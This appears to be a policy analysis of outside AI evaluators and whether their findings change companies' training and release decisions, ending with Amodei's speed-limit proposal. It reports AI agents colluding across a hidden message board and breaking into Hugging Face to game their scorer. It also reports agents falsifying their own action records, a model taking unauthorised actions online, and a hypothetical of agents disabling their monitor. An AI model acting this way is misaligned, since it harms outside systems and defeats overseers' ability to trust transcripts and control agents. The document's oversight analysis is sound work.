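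Judging the threshold partly by forecast can help a company announce a crossing sooner. Benchmark trends become clear only after several new models, so a company that waited until a doubling was statistically clear might be well past the threshold before it announced anything. But a forecast is harder for an outsider to check than a record of past scores. METR could examine how fast Anthropic's models had improved up to October. To check the November decision, it would also need Anthropic's predictions for models that did not yet exist, and the reasons for them. METR did receive some forecasts during its study.

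McCandlish promised on 5 November that within weeks Anthropic would publish its own analysis of how fast it was progressing, including where it stood against its policy. If that analysis includes expected scores for future models, with dates, outsiders will eventually be able to compare them with the actual results.

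## Do outside findings change what companies do?

Five days after METR wrote that Anthropic might already have crossed its threshold for automated research, Anthropic told investors that it had. METR's review may have influenced that statement, which did not stop Anthropic from training, using or releasing anything. A finding can affect decisions about training, use or release only if the company receives it before deciding, and the company can easily ignore it if nobody with the power to act has to read it.

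### When the evaluators arrive

| Point | Do outside evaluators arrive in time? | Who has to read their findings? |
|---|---|---|
| Before a training run | Rarely. METR's staff inside Anthropic may see plans for a run, but no company is known to wait for their opinion | Nobody |
| Before internal use | Sometimes, because some evaluators at Anthropic and OpenAI can now examine models during training | Nobody |
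| Before release | Often at Anthropic and OpenAI, though they may have only days to work | The managers who decide on the release, if they have agreed to consider outside tests |
| After an incident | Only if the company invites them | Whoever the agreement with the company names |

None of the policies and laws described earlier requires anyone to read the findings before the company goes ahead. In practice, embedded evaluators presumably talk to the company's safety staff every day. The White House Accord's board committees will receive auditors' reports, but not necessarily beforehand.

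Reviews done on a fixed schedule can easily come too late. *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes, 2026) assessed part of the August report for METR. It came out on 20 October, after Anthropic had released a newer model, Claude Opus 5.5. Anthropic could have vetoed publication but removed nothing.

A check made only before release can miss the most dangerous model a company has. Release matters most for misuse, because outsiders first get access to the model then, but an AI agent can do harm as soon as the company gives it work. The agents that broke into Hugging Face ran on GPT-5.6 Sol, which METR had tested before its release in June, and on a more powerful model that OpenAI had not released. The unreleased model did most of the work in the break-in, according to Metz and Stone in *OpenAI says it could have reacted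 sooner to prevent AI hack*, and METR's test of Sol could not have covered that model. OpenAI's models had also reached the open internet from a test environment by 26 May, before Sol was released.

Delaying a model's release can also delay outside evaluation. In November 2026 Anthropic paused the general release of new frontier models so that its safety measures could keep up, as Eadicicco (2026) reports in *Anthropic is pausing the release of advanced AI models to improve safety*. The pause was cautious, but if outsiders examined models only at release, staff could use an unreleased model for months before anyone outside the company looked at it.

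### What findings have changed

Outside findings most often change companies' documents. Anthropic revised its sabotage reports after METR's comments, and OpenAI acknowledged that METR and Redwood's work on the Hugging Face incident informed its own analysis. Such changes give readers a more accurate account but don't make a model safer.

Companies have also changed their safeguards in response to findings. METR's test attacks on Anthropic's monitoring systems exposed several new vulnerabilities, and Anthropic has since fixed some of them, according to 4o4 AI's *Red teaming Anthropic's internal agent monitoring systems*. OpenAI says that after its own summer pilot, it fixed the vulnerabilities that affected its current safeguards.

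The UK AI Security Institute reported that Claude Mythos 5 had taken unauthorised actions on the live internet during a cybersecurity test. Anthropic had also found three incidents in its own records. Business Today's *Anthropic resumes Claude testing after real world hacks* explains that Anthropic stopped outside cybersecurity testing for about a month. Before resuming, it built a system that can block a model's attempts to escape a test and alert a person, and it required evaluators to use sealed test environments. The Institute's report probably contributed to these changes, but Anthropic's own discoveries might have been enough to prompt them. Outside testing also contributed to the risk, since the firm Irregular had built the evaluations involved in all four incidents that Anthropic later disclosed, according to SC Media's *Anthropic finds 4th real-world attack by Claude agent, details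 models' 'biased reasoning'*.

There appears to be no clear public case of a company changing a decision to train, use or release a model because of an outside finding. In one possible case, in 2025, Apollo Research tested an early version of Claude Opus 4 and advised Anthropic against deploying it. Anthropic released a later version. But companies make many early versions that they never intend to release, so Apollo's advice may not have changed Anthropic's plan.

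In late 2026, Anthropic delayed the main training of its next model by at least six weeks, from November to January, and pushed back the full internal use of another model, according to The Straits Times' *Anthropic CEO Amodei outlines plan to put 'speed limit' on AI*. The delays came within weeks of METR's finding that Anthropic's progress had roughly doubled in speed. But Amodei called the training delay proactive and said no incident or credible concern about one had caused it. The article mentions METR's finding but doesn't present it as the reason.

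METR may have had more influence through its work at another company. In his September essay, Amodei gave the Hugging Face incident as one of two reasons for slowing down, and linked to METR's investigation when describing the agents' behavior. He wrote that every leading company should act as if the incident had happened to it. OpenAI had already disclosed the incident, so he would have known about it without METR, but his argument relies on the agents' willingness to sacrifice themselves for the group, which METR documented in detail.

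Findings may sometimes change decisions even though there is no clear case of it. If an evaluator privately advised a company to wait, and the company quietly delayed a launch by two weeks, the public would probably never know. A company could show such effects by recording its plan before it reads the evaluator's draft, for example "release on 14 March with the current monitoring", and later publishing the plan alongside what it did. Without such a record, a company that acted on a finding would struggle to prove it.

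### The Hugging Face investigation

OpenAI invited METR to investigate the break-in at Hugging Face. Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt (2026) report in *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* that they took no fee but used about $400,000 worth of free access to OpenAI's models. They could examine more than 70,000 messages and files that the agents had exchanged, and about 1,300 transcripts that included the agents' reasoning. OpenAI limited the investigation to the period from 26 June to 13 July and could remove any non-public information from the report.

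The investigators found that about 1,200 agents, which OpenAI had meant to keep apart, had set up a shared message board. About 700 of them joined the attack on Hugging Face. Many had been given tasks that were accidentally impossible, and were looking for a way to trick the program that scored them. They seem to have attacked mainly to learn how the scoring worked. Agents recognised that the attack was outside their assigned task but took part anyway.

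The agents also looked for ways to falsify the records of their own actions. About 7% of the transcripts the investigators evaluated contained successful falsifications, all of them small. A model that could do this on a larger scale could mislead evaluators who rely on transcripts to investigate its behaviour.

The investigators' account would have been much worse if OpenAI had limited them to the original two days instead of letting them return to fill gaps in the data. Cotra said that their view of the incident "changed in big ways" over the six days, and that they understood how the agents had organised themselves only on the last day, according to The Indian Express' *After OpenAI's bots went rogue, watchdogs were kept on a short leash*.

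On 26 August, the day METR published its findings, OpenAI released its own report. According to Metz and Stone, OpenAI acknowledged that early signals could have triggered a faster response and described plans to strengthen its monitoring of models in development. METR had not seen the report beforehand and had no mandate to check the planned fixes. METR's president, Chris Painter, testified about the incident to a Senate subcommittee on 30 September (Painter, 2026, *Chris Painter's testimony to the U.S. Senate on AI agent incidents*). Congressman Suhas Subramanyam, a co-sponsor of the FRONTIER Act, told reporters that the incident could lead to legislation. Companies could still choose whether to report such failures, and he wants to require them to do so.

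Buck Shlegeris, who runs Redwood Research, complained that the investigation had covered only a small part of what happened. The agents had also compromised OpenAI's own infrastructure, which he thought probably mattered more for judging how serious the incident was and whether OpenAI was fixing the problem. OpenAI had excluded that from the investigation, along with earlier incidents during training.

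Excluding training also made it harder to find the cause. According to The Decoder's *After Hugging Face incident, METR urges independent root cause investigations*, METR recommends that companies log incidents of misbehaviour and investigate the worst ones to find out what motivated the agents and how training produced those motives. The August investigation revealed a lot about the agents' motives, but much less about where those motives came from.

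A reader of the LessWrong copy of *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning* wanted a law that would give outsiders, after a serious enough incident, the kind of access that the US National Transportation Safety Board gets after a plane crash. The investigators admitted that concern about discouraging companies from inviting outsiders in future affected some of their choices in drafting and editing the report, though they stood by their conclusions. Investigators with a legal right of access would have less reason for that concern.

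### METR's inquiry at Anthropic

By 9 September, Anthropic had engaged METR to investigate four incidents in which its models attacked real systems during tests. According to The Straits Times' *Anthropic reports fourth cybersecurity incident with early version of Claude*, the initial agreement runs for eight weeks and can be extended by mutual consent. It lets METR read transcripts from outside the period of the incidents and allows employees to share confidential information with METR.

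These terms are much broader than OpenAI's were in August. The fourth incident took place in January, but Anthropic missed it in its first review because it had overlooked a set of test sessions. An investigator whose terms covered only the known incidents would have missed it too.

If the eight weeks began when Anthropic announced the agreement, they ended in early November. METR does not appear to have published its findings by early December, and it isn't clear whether the two sides have extended the work.

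### How to give findings force

Suppose an evaluator finds on 1 March that a new model's agents can switch off the program that monitors them, and the company plans to let its whole research department use the model from 10 March. Several measures can make it harder for the company to ignore the finding.

A company could promise in advance to delay a step until it has fixed every failure on a list of key failures, as Homewood and colleagues suggest in their most ambitious version of a compliance review. If the list included "agents can disable their own monitoring", the company would have to fix that failure before using the agents internally. This is the quickest of the four remedies and the only one that would reliably work by 10 March. But it covers only failures that someone thought to list, and a company under pressure might declare a failure fixed after a superficial repair. The evaluator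 should therefore repeat the test before the delay ends.

The evaluator could instead report to an independent board committee, which can read confidential details and overrule the chief executive. The committee could act within days if it met in time. However, directors may hesitate to delay a valuable product, and outsiders might never learn that the directors had been warned. The report would have more influence if the committee had to respond in writing and the evaluator could meet it without managers present.

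A regulator could order the company to stop and warn other companies if their agents might have the same weakness. It would also depend less on the company's goodwill than the evaluator does. But it would be hard to find officials who understand the evidence well enough to act on it in nine days. A regulator without legal powers, unlike the one in Gujarat, would add little.

Legal liability works more slowly. If the agents later attacked a hospital, the evaluator's report would be evidence that the company had known about the weakness. That gives the company a strong reason to fix the weakness, but also a reason not to invite an evaluator, or to have lawyers commission the work so that the findings stay privileged. Liability is also a poor defence against a catastrophe, because the damage might exceed everything the company owns.

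Some politicians want to go beyond lawsuits. The Tribune's *It doesn't go nearly far enough* (2026) quotes Congressman Ro Khanna calling for mandatory liability and criminal penalties when AI does something illegal. Criminal penalties might frighten executives who treat damages as a business cost, but prosecutors would still have to prove who was responsible for what an AI agent did.

These methods work better together. In the example, an agreed delay could stop the launch, the committee could make sure the repair was adequate, and the regulator could check whether other companies had the same problem. The prospect of a lawsuit would give everyone a reason to keep honest records.

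### Amodei's proposal

On 30 November 2026, Amodei published an outline for legislation with five parts: risk assessments, testing and auditing, embedded evaluators, a speed limit on AI that improves itself, and limits on the pace of development. The legislation would apply only to companies with the most advanced models, according to Diario TI's *Amodei pide leyes para frenar la IA de frontera*.

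Amodei's plan would require companies to assess the risks when they start training a new frontier model, when they start using it internally, and when they release it. Government agencies or licensed third parties would test the models, and regulators could block a training run, internal use or a release if the risk was unacceptable. A qualified agency would also set capability thresholds that a company could not cross unless its safety measures improved to match, though Amodei does not propose specific values. The plan would fill most of the gaps in the timing table and give regulators the legal power to act on a bad result.

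Under the speed limit, a company would wait perhaps 60 to 90 days before using a much more capable model to help build the next one. The company could use the model for safety work in the meantime, and an agency could extend the wait. In *Anthropic CEO calls for AI 'speed limits', delays next frontier model*, Gupta notes that Amodei compares the limit to a control rod, which slows the reaction in a nuclear reactor. Anthropic has voluntarily adopted a 14-day version and says it may lengthen the wait.

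The wait might slow AI development less than it seems. *A 60-day waiting period would delay ASI by only 126 days* (Gould and Bostock, 2026) tests the wait in a forecasting model from the AI Futures Project, a research nonprofit. In the model, a 60-day wait delayed superintelligence, meaning AI far beyond human ability, by 126 days, and a 14-day wait delayed it by 37 days. The effect was small because researchers could keep working with the previous AI model, which was only slightly worse. These figures depend on a speculative forecasting model, but the reasoning is sound.

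The wait could help outside evaluators even if it barely slowed development. Sixty days would give them about 43 working days, roughly twice the 20 that an evaluation often needs according to the AEF-1 standard, while fourteen days would give them only ten. But the evaluators would need access from the first day, and a serious finding would need to extend the wait. Otherwise a company could receive a report of serious problems on day 59 and still start using the model on day 61.

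Under Amodei's plan, states could pass stricter laws than the federal one, and a company that obeyed the federal law could still be liable for harm it carelessly caused. Mowshowitz, in *On Dario's Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*, supports both provisions but doubts that the required risk reports and audits would have much effect. He worries that a company could write a report that met the rules without being honest about the risk, and asks who would decide whether a report was good enough.

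Others want the law to go much further. Common Dreams' *As Anthropic CEO Calls for AI Slowdown, Experts and Lawmakers Warn* (2026) reports that Congressman Greg Casar and Senator Bernie Sanders have a bill to ban AI too powerful for humans to control. Amodei, Anthropic's CEO, considers a general pause neither feasible nor desirable, partly because authoritarian states might then build powerful AI first.

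According to VandeHei and Allen's *Top AI builders are telling us plainly* (2026), David Sacks called the plan obvious "regulatory capture", meaning that large companies would shape the rules to keep out smaller rivals. In a passage that Ya Libnan's *AI leaders beg* (2026) reprints, he argues that the big laboratories can afford the fixed costs of compliance, especially when they sell a single family of models, but that the plan "does not work at all" for the many small custom models that businesses use.

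Exempting smaller companies addresses much of this objection. The wait would also hurt the leading companies most, because they have the most to gain from using a new model immediately. But Sacks has a point about companies that are catching up. A challenger would face the full cost of compliance just as it became good enough to compete with Anthropic, under rules modelled partly on what Anthropic already does. Congress could reduce Anthropic's advantage by paying for a challenger's first audits and ensuring that no company helps choose the agency's staff.

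### Should evaluators have a veto?

Amodei would give regulators the power to block a model. A contract or law could instead give that power to an evaluator, so no company could ignore the evaluator's findings. But there are good reasons not to give a private evaluator a permanent veto.

Evaluators make mistakes, and most models they examine may be safe enough to release. Suppose that 5% of planned releases are too dangerous, and that an evaluator blocks 80% of those but also wrongly blocks 10% of the rest. Out of 1,000 releases, it would correctly stop 40 and wrongly stop 95, so about 70% of its vetoes would be mistakes. That might be acceptable to prevent a catastrophe, but it would be hard to defend if each mistake permanently kept a useful medical model from the public.

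A veto would also give a small private group a lot of power over a technology that affects everybody. Voters can't remove METR's staff, and a company would need a way to appeal. Managers might think less carefully about safety if they could say that the evaluator had approved the model. A company that could choose its evaluator would have a much stronger reason to pick a lenient one, or to invite nobody.

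A veto might also make the evaluator more reluctant to publish criticism. At present METR can agree with a company's conclusion and still publish a list of faults in the argument. If it had a veto, readers would reasonably ask why it had let the model go ahead despite those faults.

Sacks's warning about queues also applies to a veto. In August he pointed out that US regulators take years to approve new drugs and aircraft (Freedom Bunker's *The Man Who Saw Through Anthropic Before The Rest Of The World*, 2026). AI companies release models every few weeks, so even a much faster system could have a long queue if it had too few evaluators.

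A temporary hold would avoid most of these problems. If an evaluator found a failure that was on an agreed list, it could stop the next step for up to 20 working days while the company fixed the problem or showed that the finding was wrong. If they still disagreed after that, the board, or a regulator where one had the power, would decide and publish its reasons. A false alarm would delay the company by a month at most, and the final decision would stay with people who are accountable for it. A reckless board could still go ahead, but the public would know that an evaluator had objected.
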